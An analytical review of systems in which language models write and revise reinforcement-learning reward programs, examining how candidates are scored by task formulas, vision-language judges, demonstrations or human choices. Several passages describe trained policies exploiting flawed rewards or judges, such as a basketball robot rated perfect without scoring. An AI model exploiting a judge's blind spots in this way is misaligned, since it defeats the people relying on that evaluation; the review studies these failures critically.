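The basketball result is hard to believe. The robot never scored a basket, yet it received a perfect alignment score of 1.00. GPT-4.1 was instructed to give the top rating only to videos in which the robot performs every action and reaches every goal. Lee and colleagues report that rewards for catching the ball kept the robot from learning to throw it, so GPT-4.1 apparently gave full marks to a robot that caught the ball and did little else. This task accounts for more than half of the alignment gap between the Reward Design Agent and Eureka on HumanoidBench. Without it, their averages are 0.60 and 0.46.

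The description of the scoring doesn't quite match the published scores either. Lee and colleagues say they divided the ratings by 5, but then no score could be below 0.2, and several are 0.00 or 0.04. They probably subtracted 1 and divided by 4. They also describe 60 ratings per task, from three seeds, five videos and four repetitions. Yet all 64 published alignment scores are multiples of 1/24, allowing for rounding. Six ratings per task would produce this pattern, but 60 almost certainly would not, so the scores may be based on fewer ratings than described.

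A more general worry is that a vision-language model both steers the search and judges the result. Lee and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 as the judge so that GPT-5 wouldn't grade its own work. But the two models come from the same company and may miss the same errors, such as a hand that hovers just short of a box. The search tries eight candidates in each of five iterations, which gives it 40 chances to find a policy that looks right to such a model but isn't. A few dozen human ratings would help settle whether this is a problem, but Lee and colleagues report none.

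### What did the ablation change?

To find out which part of the system helps, Lee and colleagues started from Eureka and added one part at a time, on the charger and package tasks:

| Version | Alignment | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| + training continues from the previous best policy | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| + trajectory analysis | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| + subtasks (the full Reward Design Agent) | 0.84 | 1.00 |

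The paper concludes that visual feedback is the critical mechanism for detecting and correcting misaligned behaviour. The jump in the third row is large, and examining rollouts very likely contributed to it. But trajectory analysis probably changed several things at once.

The versions may differ in how they choose the winning candidate. The full system chooses by the score from the rollout analysis. The appendix calls the feedback the key difference from Eureka, but doesn't give a selection rule for the Eureka baseline or the two versions in between. If the baseline chose by success rate, as the original Eureka did, and the third version chose by visual score, then the jump reflects both better feedback and better selection.

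Selection alone could raise alignment steeply, even if the model received no feedback. Suppose that all eight candidates in an iteration deliver the package, and that each has a one-in-five chance of pushing it properly. Success rates can't separate them, so a search that ranks by success picks a proper push 20% of the time. A search that can detect a proper push picks one whenever there is at least one among the eight, which is 83% of the time. On the charger task, every candidate may have a success rate of zero, but a visual score can still rank an arm that carries the charger to the socket above one that drops it.

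The prompts also differ. The one for trajectory analysis lists typical faults: components that are too small or saturated, a component that overshadows the others, and a reward that stays switched off. Eureka's prompt in this comparison has no such list, and it also lacks the original Eureka's three rules for reading the statistics. Wang and colleagues found in their grid worlds that a fixed list of faults recovered much of the benefit of feedback, so some of the gain here may come from the prompt's advice. The model also received component values for each step, so the images may have contributed less than the name "visual analysis" implies.

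Testing four versions of the search would separate the effects of feedback and selection. Two would use statistics as feedback and two would use descriptions of the agent's behaviour, with one of each pair selecting by success and the other by visual score. A fifth version, with the values for each step but no images, would show what the images add.

The last row of the table gives the full system a success rate of 1.00, but in the results for individual tasks it succeeds 67% of the time on the charger and 100% on the package, which averages to 0.84. The alignment scores for the same two tasks do average to the 0.84 in the ablation. If 0.84 is also the right figure for success, the subtasks added almost nothing to the 0.83 that the system achieved without them.

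### Other systems that describe behaviour

Researchers have built several other systems that return descriptions of behaviour to the model. In *VIRAL*, Cuzin-Rambaud, Komlenovic and colleagues (2025) used small open models for this. One model writes the reward program, a second watches a video of the trained agent and describes it, and a critic model turns the description and the training statistics into suggestions. They tested one round of this feedback on LunarLander, in which a spacecraft has to land between two poles, with ten runs for each condition and 100 test landings per run. The feedback improved the success rate by 18.33% on average. But they compared it only with no revision, so the result doesn't show whether the video helped more than the statistics, or more than a second attempt without feedback would have.

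Krafton AI's *Prompt-to-Policy* (2026), an open-source system by Chung and colleagues, judges behaviour with both a test program and a vision-language model. A user types a request such as "do a backflip", and one language-model agent writes the reward while another writes the test program. PPO then trains policies with several seeds and settings. The test program and the vision-language model judge the policies independently, and a further agent merges the verdicts. If the result falls short, a revising agent diagnoses the failure and rewrites the reward. It can also change the learning algorithm's settings, which is sensible in practice because how well a reward works depends on the learner. However, this makes it harder to tell whether a new reward or a new setting caused an improvement.

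Two judges could catch errors like the one in the basketball task, where a test program would have detected that no ball went through the hoop. The documentation includes a benchmark script and a set of test cases but no scores, so there is no evidence yet on how well the combination works.

Better evidence comes from *Embodied Learning of Reward for Musculoskeletal Control with Vision Language Models* (Soedarmadji, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which mainly uses a simulated human body with 206 joints and 700 muscle-tendon units. Its system, MoVLR, keeps a single reward program. A planner computes the movements for each new version in minutes, without training a policy. A vision-language model compares a video of the new movement with the best video so far, keeps the better reward, and describes what is wrong with the movement. A language model then uses that description to rewrite the program.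 Because a single assessment can be wrong, the system collects several for each movement.

Soedarmadji and colleagues report that MoVLR's bodies walked further in ten seconds on flat, sloped and rough ground than those of any other method they compared, including Eureka. With a model of an ostrich, MoVLR did slightly worse than the human-written reward. In two manipulation tasks, pouring from a bottle and turning a cube, MoVLR had smaller average errors in position and orientation than Eureka or the human rewards. These results are distances and angles, so unlike the alignment scores for the Reward Design Agent, they aren't scored by a vision-language model. They suggest that descriptions of behaviour can improve performance as well as style. However, they don't isolate the effect of the descriptions, because in MoVLR too, the model that writes the feedback also selects the winning candidate.

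## What does the search need in order to score a candidate?

A search has to choose which candidate to keep, in addition to using feedback for the rewrites. Eureka chooses with the task score *F*, a measure of success that people had written for all 29 tasks before any search began. These formulas came with the benchmarks, but an engineer with a new task usually has to write one first.

### What a task score looks like

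Most of the scores in *Eureka* are short:

| Task | Task score *F* |
|---|---|
| Ant and Humanoid: run forward | Distance gained per step |
| Cabinet: open a drawer with a robot arm | 1 if the drawer's position is above 0.39, otherwise 0 |
| Shadow Hand: turn an object | Targets reached in a row, each with a rotation error below 0.1 radians |
| The 20 two-handed Dexterity tasks | 1 for success, 0 for failure |

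*F* ranks the candidates, appears in the reward reflection and grades the final program. A mistake in *F* therefore distorts the ranking, the feedback and the final grade in the same direction, so that grade can't reveal it.

Even a one-line score involves some judgement. In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) set the threshold for an open cabinet drawer at 0.35. A drawer that stops at 0.37 therefore counts as open in their experiments but not in Eureka's.

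The scores also use information that is easy to get only in a simulator. Cardenoso and Caarls note that in NVIDIA's later release of Eureka, the score for running depends on a stored progress variable that is not in the observation code given to the language model. To rewrite this score as average forward speed, they had to call the simulator's internal functions. Scoring a drawer task on a physical robot would require a sensor for the drawer.

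The drawer score is easy to check with a single comparison, but as a reward it would be too sparse for an untrained arm to learn much from. It can still work as a task score because the search only uses it to rank finished policies. But if all sixteen candidates score zero, the choice of winner is arbitrary, and the next sixteen programs are rewrites of a program that has shown no merit.

The running score changes at every step, so a policy can learn from it directly, but it doesn't measure how the robot runs.

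### What happens to the parts that *F* leaves out?

Suppose the humanoid should run with a natural gait. Most people could pick the more natural of two videos, but few could write down the rule they used. A score that penalises differences between the left and right strides would not penalise hopping on both feet, and one that penalises energy use may favour a slow shuffle. Each correction adds another term and another weight, which brings back the guesswork that makes reward functions hard to write. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025, a different group from the one behind Eureka) says that designing *F* is not necessarily simpler than designing the reward itself.

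Suppose the engineer scores only speed and ignores gait. If faster candidates tend to run less naturally, selecting for speed makes the gait worse, whereas if speed and gait were unrelated, the fastest candidate would on average have an ordinary gait. Say both qualities follow bell curves with a correlation of −0.5. The fastest of 16 candidates is then on average 1.77 standard deviations faster than a typical one and 0.88 less natural. The fastest of 80 is 2.43 faster and 1.21 less natural. A larger search here improves *F* further but also makes the gait worse.

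Rewriting the reward function can make this worse, because the reflection contains no number for gait, so nothing in it prompts the model to preserve the gait. The robot that threw its package instead of pushing it is probably an example.

People often discover what a measure leaves out only when they watch the resulting behavior. Researchers on autonomous racing had measured fair driving by time in contact with other cars. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues found that some of their agents gained an advantage by taking illegal shortcuts, so they had to count time off the track as well.

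### Can the model write its own score?

Cardenoso and Caarls built a system called LEARN-Opt that needs no hand-written *F* during the search. The user supplies a one-sentence objective and a text description of the robot, including a list of its actions and observations. GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, works from these:

1. It writes eight reward programs, and a policy trains on each of them.
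2. The system records the trained policies' actions and observations as tables of numbers.
3. The model reasons about what good behaviour would look like, proposes a measurement, and writes code that computes it from the tables and ranks the candidates. This code is called an *analyser*.
4. The model repeats step 3 until there are three analysers. Each votes for a candidate, and the majority wins.
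5. The model rewrites the winner, using its code and measurements as feedback. The search runs for five iterations with the same three analysers.

A vote among three programs replaces *F*. The method now assumes that the description tells the model which recorded numbers amount to success. In these experiments, the descriptions nearly state how to measure it. For balancing a pole on a cart, the description explains that upright means a pole angle of zero, and the hand-written score is the mean squared pole angle. For a quadcopter hovering at a point, the list of observations includes its distance from that point. Cardenoso and Caarls prepared the descriptions themselves from public documentation and the simulator's source code. A task such as walking with a natural gait would be a harder test of the assumption.

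They ran LEARN-Opt and Eureka ten times each on five tasks, retrained every final program with four new seeds, and graded the policies with hand-written scores. They also ran a version of LEARN-Opt that used those scores during the search in place of the vote. Each cell below gives the best of the ten runs and then their mean:

| Task and score | Default reward | Eureka | LEARN-Opt | LEARN-Opt with hand-written *F* |
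|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant: speed | 7.04 | 7.82 / 5.55 | 8.07 / 5.30 | 7.49 / 7.01 |
| Humanoid: speed | 5.79 | 5.90 / 3.99 | 5.42 / 4.46 | 5.14 / 4.53 |
| Cabinet: share of steps with drawer open | 0.36 | 0.26 / 0.07 | 0.52 / 0.15 | 0.54 / 0.16 |
| Quadcopter: distance from goal (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.34 / 0.54 | 0.39 / 0.75 | 0.37 / 0.46 |
| Cart and pole: squared angle × 1,000 (lower is better) | 4.80 | 4.52 / 5.02 | 3.40 / 5.59 | 3.38 / 6.88 |

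On every task, the average run of each version did worse than the simulator's default reward. The best of ten runs often beat the default, and Cardenoso and Caarls conclude that users should run the search many times and keep the best result. But they used the hand-written score to identify the best run. A user without such a score would have to pick a run at random, or have the analysers vote again across the ten final programs, which the paper doesn't test. The best results are probably also a little inflated, because Cardenoso and Caarls used the same four seeds to pick the best run and to score it.

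The last two columns show the effect of removing *F* most directly, since the rest of the system is the same. On the Ant task, the hand-written score raised the mean speed from 5.30 to 7.01 and cut the standard deviation between runs from 2.50 to 0.41. The quadcopter's mean distance from its goal fell from 0.75 to 0.46, and its standard deviation from 0.49 to 0.09. Results for the humanoid and the cabinet hardly changed, and those for the pole got worse. So the model's own scores can work, but on some tasks they make a search much less reliable.

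The comparison with Eureka is weaker evidence about scoring, because Eureka reads source code instead of the prepared description. Cardenoso and Caarls attribute Eureka's failure on the cabinet task to a gap between that code and the stated objective.

Hand-written scores also influenced the design of LEARN-Opt. To choose its settings, Cardenoso and Caarls checked how often the vote picked the same winner as the hand-written score across 150 sets of candidates. Agreement rose with the number of analysers, up to about three, and fell when each analyser used more measurements.

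### Comparing racing drivers in pairs

Ma, Subramanian and colleagues deliberately chose a vague objective for the video game Gran Turismo 7, which was to "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". Sportsmanship would be hard for a model to turn into a measurement, but the model may still be able to identify which of two drivers showed more of it.

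In each iteration, GPT-4o writes ten reward programs, and a separate driving policy trains on each of five of them. GPT-4.1 then compares all ten pairs of the resulting drivers. It receives up to three minutes of each driver's race, cut into 15-second clips, with ten frames per second and the game's data for every frame. It describes matching clips side by side, and then a language model reads all the descriptions and names the better driver, with no ties allowed.

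A *Bradley-Terry model* turns these verdicts into a ranking. It gives each driver *i* a strength *b*ᵢ, chosen so that the probability of *i* beating *j* is

*b*ᵢ / (*b*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ).

When every pair meets exactly once, this gives the same order as counting wins. The top driver's reward program goes into the next prompt.

Here the model's pairwise verdicts replace *F*, which assumes that the model picks the same drivers as people who know the game. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues checked this with ten such people, who judged pairs of drivers from videos without knowing the model's verdicts. The people agreed with one another 78.54% of the time, and the model agreed with them 74.14% of the time. Guessing would give about 50%. The model reached 71.48% from the game data alone and 62.96% from video alone, so most of its skill came from the game data.

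The model also receives only the start of a recording that lasts 10 to 30 minutes, so a driver who fouls late in the race could go unnoticed.

The search still needs a lot of human input. People named and commented the state variables that the language model reads, and told it that a car is out of bounds when any of its four tyres leaves the racing area. After each iteration, one of the researchers watched the winning driver and wrote comments for the next prompt.

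To find out how much the comments matter, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues ran three versions of the search ten times each, with four iterations per search:

| Version | Searches with an acceptable final driver | Searches that beat GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|
| Five trained candidates, with human comments | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One candidate, with human comments (similar to Text2Reward) | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
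| Five trained candidates, no human comments | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

GT Sophy, Sony's champion-level racing agent, learned from a reward that experts had refined over a long time, so matching it in even a few searches is impressive.

The difference between ten and eight acceptable drivers could easily be chance, but the drop to three is too large for that. A single candidate with a person's comments did better than five candidates with no person involved and the model choosing among them. The model's verdicts can apparently stand in for *F* when choosing a winner, but they don't replace a person's comments on what is wrong with it.

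The version without human comments had another disadvantage. A language model summarised the driver's behaviour instead, under instructions not to say whether anything was good or bad. The researcher's comments presumably included such judgements, so a model allowed to criticise the driver might have done better.

The system also reuses its verdicts to save training. Before training begins, it checks how well each new reward program agrees with the *n* verdicts stored so far, and keeps the five best of the ten programs. The agreement score is

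(2*P* − *n*) / *n*,

where *P* is the number of verdicts the program agrees with. It is 1 for full agreement and 0 for agreement on half of them. CARD's ranking test works in a similar way. But Ma, Subramanian and colleagues found that this score predicted the results of training comfortably better than chance only with about 100 verdicts. Each search collects ten per iteration, so it had at most 30 when it filtered for the last time. The filter probably did little more than pick five programs at random.

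The final grading again used a hand-written measure, which placed a driver last if it spent more time touching other cars or off the track than the worst of five GT Sophy agents. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that this rule favours GT Sophy. They also used the system to produce drivers that race in reverse or drift through corners, and relied on people's judgement instead of a numerical score to assess those behaviours.

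### Learning the score from demonstrations

A person who can't describe a task in a formula may still be able to show it. *Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from recordings of an expert and looks for a reward function that would explain the expert's behaviour. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) does this with reward programs. Its language model receives only states from expert recordings and from a policy that acts at random, without a description of the task.

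GRACE replaces *F* with a measure of how well a program separates expert states from the others. It first converts the reward *r* for a state into a number between 0 and 1,

*D* = exp(*r*) / (exp(*r*) + π),

where π is the probability that the policy would take the recorded action. If π is 0.5, a reward of 2 gives *D* = 0.94 and a reward of −2 gives *D* = 0.21. The program's score is

average of log *D* over expert states + average of log(1 − *D*) over the other states,

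so it rises when expert states get high rewards and the others get low ones. No policy has to train before a program gets its score. The language model sees the states that the program gets wrong and rewrites the code, for up to 100 generations. A policy can then train on the best program, and its own attempts join the negative examples in case they expose a loophole.

Sapora and colleagues tested this on 20 levels of BabyAI, a grid world with instructions such as opening a door of a certain colour. With eight expert recordings per level, the programs separated expert states from negative ones perfectly, even in recordings that the search had not used. Policies trained on them often did as well as policies trained on the true sparse reward, and sometimes much better. In OpenDoorLoc, they succeeded every time, compared with 39% for the true reward. But separating recorded states isn't always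 enough to train a good policy. In OpenMatchingDoor, where the agent has to open the door that matches a key, the policies succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 79% for the true reward.

With GPT-4o writing the code, the policies reached 77% to 97% of the return that the true reward produced on four MuJoCo running and hopping tasks. These searches needed about 2,000 calls to the language model per task.

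The new assumption is that the recordings show what matters. In a level where the agent must open two doors in a given order, GRACE often produced a reward that ignored the order. In another, where the agent must move two balls to opposite rooms, the reward sometimes gave credit for picking them up and dropping them anywhere. Sapora and colleagues say that a suitable negative example would easily fix such errors. That is probably true, but whoever supplies the example has to know about the error. They also suggest treating everything the trained policy does as a negative example, which avoids this problem but could penalise a policy for succeeding.

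The recordings also contain some information about success. BabyAI ends an episode when the agent completes the task, and Sapora and colleagues used only the last state of each expert recording as a positive example, so the environment's success check had already determined which states were chosen. The experts were also programs, written to solve the levels.

GRACE has an extra step for rewards that separate the states well but train poorly. The language model receives complete expert recordings and reshapes the reward so that it rises steadily along them. In the two-door level, the agent got stuck when trained on the original reward but solved the task after the reward was reshaped. But recognizing that this step is needed means noticing that the trained policy is doing badly, which again requires a measure of success or a person watching.

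### Ranking rewards against a single recording

*PROF* (Sun, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), which shares some authors with CARD, goes further and scores reward programs with one expert recording and no training. It addresses *offline imitation learning*, in which a policy has to learn from a fixed set of recordings and can't practise in the environment. The search therefore can't test a trained policy, which rules out a score like Eureka's.

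PROF relies on two ideas. The expert should earn at least as much total reward as any other recording in the dataset, and more than a copy of its own recording with random noise added. The system makes 10,000 noisy copies and gives each reward program a *dominance score*:

*S* = ½ × (share of dataset recordings with total reward ≤ λ + share of noisy copies with total reward < λ).

The threshold λ is the expert's total reward plus a tolerance of 1%. If the expert earns 1,000, λ is 1,010. If 90% of the dataset and 96% of the noisy copies fall below that, *S* is 0.93.

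A language model writes five programs, compares the highest-scoring one with the lowest, explains the difference, and uses the explanation to write five improved versions. Scoring a program takes minutes. At the end, the best program fills in the rewards for the whole dataset, and a standard offline algorithm trains a policy on it.

The dominance score assumes that a reward is good if it ranks the expert highest, and this assumption can fail badly. Suppose a program gives a reward of 1 at every step, whatever the robot does. If every recording lasts 1,000 steps, the expert, the rest of the dataset and all the noisy copies each get a total reward of 1,000. These totals are all below the threshold of 1,010, so the published formula gives this useless program a perfect score of 1. A language model asked for a running reward is unlikely to write such a program, but the example shows that a high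 score doesn't guarantee a useful reward.

The experiments support this. Sun, Lyu and colleagues tested PROF on D4RL, a standard collection of recorded data for simulated robots, where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. Across nine running and hopping datasets, policies trained with the first drafts of the reward programs scored a total of 686.4. The total was 724.8 after one round of rewriting, 719.1 after two and 700.0 after three. The dominance score of the chosen program can't fall from one round to the next, because the system keeps all earlier programs. So the programs chosen after the second and third rounds had dominance scores at least as high as those chosen after the first, but they produced worse policies overall. Each version's programs came from a single search, however, so repeating the searches might give a different pattern.

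At its best, PROF did slightly better than the same algorithm with the true rewards, which totalled 692.4. On six maze datasets it reached 409.4, compared with 378.0. The most striking result reported for PROF, an average improvement of 102.3% on eight hand-manipulation datasets, depends on very small scores, including a rise from 0.1 to 0.5 that counts as 400%. The total for those eight datasets rose from 116.4 to 150.1, or about 29%.

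These experiments still made some use of the true rewards. The main results use one round of rewriting for the running tasks and two for the others, the settings that gave the best true scores. The expert demonstration was the one with the highest true reward in the dataset or, in the mazes, one that reached the goal. For a new task with no true reward, a person would have to choose or record the demonstration, and the method would treat it as expert behaviour even if it was mediocre.

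## Can human judgement replace the task score?

People can describe what a policy does wrong, which helps the language model rewrite the reward program, or they can choose between policies, which decides which program the model rewrites. In Eureka, the task score *F* contributes to both the rewriting and the choice. In Text2Reward, people only commented on policies, but in later systems they also choose between them.

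### Four comments on a running humanoid

Ma and colleagues tried using human comments as feedback for the simulated humanoid, because a natural gait is hard to express as a formula. GPT-4 wrote one program per iteration instead of sixteen, and a person's comment replaced the training statistics. They kept the comments colloquial so that giving feedback wouldn't require expertise.

The first policy moved forward in squat jumps, and the person asked for running. The second alternated its legs but kept its torso very low, like a duck. After a request for upright running, the third hopped on one foot. In the fourth comment, the person asked GPT-4 to restore the penalty for a low torso that it had dropped, a change they could only have noticed by reading the code.

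Ma and colleagues then showed 20 students from outside the project two videos in random order, one of the policy trained with human comments and one of the best policy from the automatic search. A large majority preferred the policy trained with human comments, although it ran a bit slower.

This is a very small test, with one task, one series of four comments and one pair of videos. With twenty viewers, it can show that people prefer one video to the other, but not that another person's comments would work as well.

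The code also follows the human comments less closely than it appears to. After the first comment, GPT-4 added a penalty for having both feet off the ground, but the penalty uses the forces in two joints instead of the force sensor readings, which come later in the list of inputs. The new component for alternating legs rewards a difference between two joint angles, so a robot can collect the reward by holding the joints apart without alternating its legs. The robot did alternate its legs under the next policy, perhaps because of another part of the edit, or by luck.

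### How REvolve turns choices into ratings

In *REvolve*, Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024) had people choose between policies as well as comment on them. Like the Gran Turismo researchers, they doubt that a good *F* is any easier to write than a good reward. They tested their system on a simulated car, a humanoid that has to run without falling, and a robot hand that has to open a door.

GPT-4 writes 16 reward programs per generation for seven generations, and a policy trains on each. An evaluator watches two video clips of 30 to 40 seconds, from two different policies, and picks the better one or declares a tie. The system converts these choices into Elo ratings, which chess uses to rank players. Every policy starts at 1500. If policies A and B have ratings *a* and *b*, the expected result for A is

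*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*b* − *a*)/400)),

and after the comparison A's rating changes by

32 × (result − *E*),

where the result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Between two policies at 1500, the winner gains 16 points and the loser drops 16. If a policy at 1600 beats one at 1400, it gains only about 8, but if it loses, it drops 24. Evaluators also compare policies from different generations, which keeps old and new ratings on one scale.

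Hazra and colleagues divide the programs into 13 groups, with occasional moves between them, and the better-rated groups and programs are more likely to supply parents for new programs. GPT-4 creates each new program by *mutation* or *crossover*, with equal probability. A mutation changes one component of a single parent, and a crossover combines the best components of two parents. The new program joins its group only if its rating is at least the group's average.

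Evaluators also tick boxes for what they liked and what needs improvement, and a template turns the ticks into sentences for GPT-4. The boxes are fixed in advance, so an evaluator who notices a fault they don't cover has no way to report it. The crossover prompt also includes the usual statistics on reward components.

### People against formulas

Hazra and colleagues compared four searches with the same number of candidates. REvolve and Eureka each ran once with human choices and comments and once in an automatic version, with a hand-written score and training statistics. A fresh group of evaluators then compared the best policies from each:

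| Task | REvolve, human | REvolve, automatic | Eureka, human | Eureka, automatic | Expert-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1575 | 1529 | 1499 | 1411 | 1397 |
| Humanoid | 1586 | 1514 | 1557 | 1434 | 1407 |
| Hand and door | 1594 | 1524 | 1522 | 1443 | 1415 |

The human version of each search scored 46 to 123 Elo points higher than its automatic version on every task. By the Elo formula, evaluators would prefer the human version 57% to 67% of the time. The real preference may be stronger, because all ratings start at 1500 and take many comparisons to spread out.

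The human versions also did better on the hand-written scores, which is more surprising than people preferring policies that other people selected, because the automatic versions used those scores directly for selection. Given the same candidates, voting can hardly raise a score more than picking the highest scorer does, so the advantage probably came from the comments, which gave GPT-4 more information than the statistics did. Hazra and colleagues also suspect that the automatic feedback was too sparse on two of the tasks. But they ran each search with only two random seeds and changed the feedback and the selection together, so this explanation is an inference.

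The driving prompt also specified most of what the hand-written score measures, namely smooth driving close to the centre of the road at 9.0 to 10.5 metres per second.

### Picking the best and the worst

*ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) uses a person's choices without any comments. In each iteration, its system, In-Context Preference Learning, draws six working reward programs and trains a policy on each. A person watches a video of each policy and picks the best and the worst. After five iterations, the person chooses an overall winner from the five picked as best.

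The next prompt contains the code and component statistics of both chosen programs, labelled as a good and a bad example, with an instruction to modify the good one. It also includes the statistics for the favourites of earlier iterations and a second model's description of how each differs from the one before. The prompt doesn't include the person's reason for the choice, so the model has to infer it from the differences.

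The usual alternative is *preference-based reinforcement learning*. A neural network called a reward model learns from many choices to predict which of two recordings a person will prefer, and the policy trains on the network's output. Yu and colleagues compared their system, ICPL, with three such methods. They count each comparison of two videos as one query. A full ICPL search uses 49 queries, and they gave the reward models up to 15,000.

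Most of this comparison used no people at all. A simulated judge read off *F* and always picked the highest and lowest scorer correctly. Five volunteers later repeated five of the tasks, judging by video alone. The table gives the highest score from five repetitions, and for the reward models it takes the best of the three methods:

| Task | Reward model, 49 queries | Reward model, 15,000 queries | 30 first drafts | ICPL, simulated judge | ICPL, real people |
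|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant: speed | 5.99 | 8.54 | 9.35 | 12.04 | 11.14 |
| Humanoid: speed | 3.67 | 6.16 | 8.31 | 9.23 | 8.39 |
| Shadow Hand: targets in a row | 0.26 | 0.32 | 9.48 | 13.23 | 10.74 |
| Allegro Hand: targets in a row | 0.20 | 0.28 | 23.88 | 25.03 | 24.13 |
| Quadcopter: distance from goal (lower is better) | 1.07 | 0.23 | 0.041 | 0.020 | 0.018 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that their method needs at least 30 times fewer queries. The gap is wider on these five tasks, where the reward models still performed worse with 15,000 queries, about 300 times as many as the method's 49.

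But most of the gap has little to do with learning from preferences. A reward model starts with no idea what the task is, while the language model reads a description of it and the simulator's code. Thirty first drafts, written without any feedback, already beat the reward models with 15,000 queries on all five tasks. (*F* picked the best of the thirty. A person could do it with 29 comparisons.)

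The last three columns give a fairer comparison. With a perfect judge, rewriting beat the same number of first drafts on every task in the table. This is further evidence that rewriting helps, but the scores come from single training runs with no retest, so they overstate the benefit.

The simulated judge's results also suggest that identifying the best and worst programs by *F* is enough, without giving the model the values themselves. Yu and colleagues ran Eureka with six candidates per iteration and the actual values of *F* in the prompt, and it did about as well as ICPL, scoring 10.86 on Ant and 9.06 on Humanoid.

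Searches guided by real people did worse than those guided by the simulated judge on four of the five tasks. Their rewards still beat the first drafts on all five, but only barely on the humanoid, and Yu and colleagues count a gain on just three. Some or all of that improvement could come from a better model, because the experiments with people used the newer GPT-4o, while the first drafts came from GPT-4.

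### Rewarding a promising failure

Two further volunteers used the system to make a humanoid jump like a real person, a task without an *F*. Most policies jumped by lifting one leg and pushing off with the other. A score for height would have counted this as a success, but Yu and colleagues found that candidates that produced this jump improved little in later iterations.

In the first iteration of one search, a volunteer picked a humanoid that seemed to be trying to jump with both legs but never left the ground. By the fifth and sixth iterations, the humanoid was bending both legs and lowering its upper body before take-off. Of 20 new viewers, 17 preferred the result to the one another volunteer had chosen as the best of 180 first drafts.

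If viewers had no preference, 17 or more would choose this video in about one in 800 such tests. But as with Eureka's running humanoid, the vote concerns a single pair of videos. I think the volunteer's first choice is more interesting, because a person can recognise the beginnings of the right movement before a policy has achieved anything that a score would measure.

### How much watching does this take?

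The number of comparisons a person must make depends on how much of the ranking the search needs. To find the best of *K* videos, a person can compare the first two, then the winner with the third, and so on, which takes *K* − 1 comparisons. Finding the worst of the others takes *K* − 2 more. With six videos, that is 9 comparisons per iteration and 45 over five iterations. Choosing the best of the five iterations' favourites takes another 4, which brings the total to 49.

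For a search as wide as Eureka's, with 16 candidates, the labour grows as follows. The viewing time assumes two 35-second clips per comparison.

| What people do | Comparisons per iteration | Over five iterations | Viewing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the best | 15 | 75 | 1.5 hours |
| Find the best and the worst | 29 | 145 | 2.8 hours |
| Compare every pair once | 120 | 600 | 11.7 hours |
| Ten people judge 20 pairs each, as in REvolve | 200 | 1,000 | 19.4 hours |

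REvolve used 1,400 comparisons over seven generations, which amounted to about 27 hours of video. Each evaluator needed only about 23 minutes per generation.

Picking the worst video as well as the best may not be worth the extra comparisons. Yu and colleagues ran two reduced versions of their system that differed only in whether the prompt contained the bad example. Leaving it out gave better results on four tasks and worse results on three, with two tied. This difference looks like noise, and picking only the best video takes about half as many comparisons.

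As with Text2Reward, people probably find it harder to wait for training to finish than to watch the results. One ICPL experiment took two to three days. For REvolve's driving task, each generation trained for about 50 hours on 16 graphics processors, so seven generations would take about two weeks.

### Judges who disagree

People make mistakes even on a simple question such as which robot runs faster. In the first iteration of one humanoid search by Yu and colleagues, a volunteer compared six policies and picked the second best, with a true score of 4.52, over the best, with 5.94. The mistake happened because the volunteer judged speed by how quickly a robot left the picture, and the two fastest robots ran in slightly different directions. The volunteer chose the second-best policy again in the fourth iteration. The true score of the volunteer's favourite still rose from 4.52 to 6.98 over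 five iterations, because a search can make progress from a good reward function that isn't the best one.

The agreement between judges gives a rough idea of how reliable one choice is. In the Gran Turismo study, people agreed with one another 78.5% of the time. Suppose every pair has a right answer and each person finds it with probability *q*, independently of the others. Two people then agree with probability

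*q*² + (1 − *q*)²,

which is 78.5% when *q* is about 0.88. A majority of three such people would be right 96% of the time, for three times the labour.

The order of the comparisons also affects how often the best video is chosen. If one person compares 16 videos in sequence, always keeping the winner, the best video is the final choice about 40% of the time at *q* = 0.88. A knockout tournament also takes 15 comparisons, but the best video has to win only four of them, so it is chosen 60% of the time. In practice, most errors will be between policies that are nearly equal, where a wrong choice makes little difference.

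More votes don't help when evaluators want different things. If half prefer a cautious driver and half a brisk one, the rating averages two different preferences, and the winner may depend on who took part. More votes also can't remove the luck of a single training run, because everyone is judging the same policy.

### What a short video hides

Some tasks can't be judged by eye. Yu and colleagues left out a task in which a four-legged robot has to follow random velocity commands, since viewers couldn't tell from a video whether it was doing so.

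People watching short clips can also easily miss rare failures. Suppose a car crashes on average once every five minutes of driving. About 11% of 35-second clips would show a crash, and the car would look safe in the rest. A score computed over hundreds of simulated episodes would easily reveal the problem.

REvolve's car may have benefited from this. Evaluators rated it at 1575, just below a human driver at 1586, so they would have preferred the human only about 52% of the time. Hazra and colleagues then used the same reward to train new policies in heavier traffic. These lasted an average of 135 out of 1,000 steps, while the human driver completed all 1,000. The heavier traffic made driving harder, so this result doesn't prove that the original car was unsafe, but similar ratings on short clips are weak evidence that it drives about as well as a human.

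The hand-written score was no better here. The new policies scored 0.68 and the human driver 0.75, probably because the score averages speed and position only over the steps driven. A viewer who watched a whole episode would be unlikely to rate them so similarly.

A video doesn't show mistakes in the reward program either. The program the volunteer chose in the first iteration of the humanoid search has three components meant to penalise large forces, extreme joint angles and large actions. Each one subtracts 0.01 × exp(−*x*), where *x* is the quantity to be penalised. This penalty is largest when *x* is zero and vanishes as *x* grows, so all three components favour what they were meant to discourage. They are too small to matter much. GPT-4o spent the following iterations adjusting their weights and temperatures without correcting the sign. A brief look at the code might have revealed the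 mistake to the volunteer.

### What a comment adds to a choice

Choosing the best and worst of six videos has 30 possible outcomes, which gives a model very little information for deciding which of five components to change and in which direction. If the best program differs from the worst in all five, the choice doesn't show which difference the person cared about. In the comment about the duck walk, the person named the fault, a low torso, and said the alternating legs were right and should stay.

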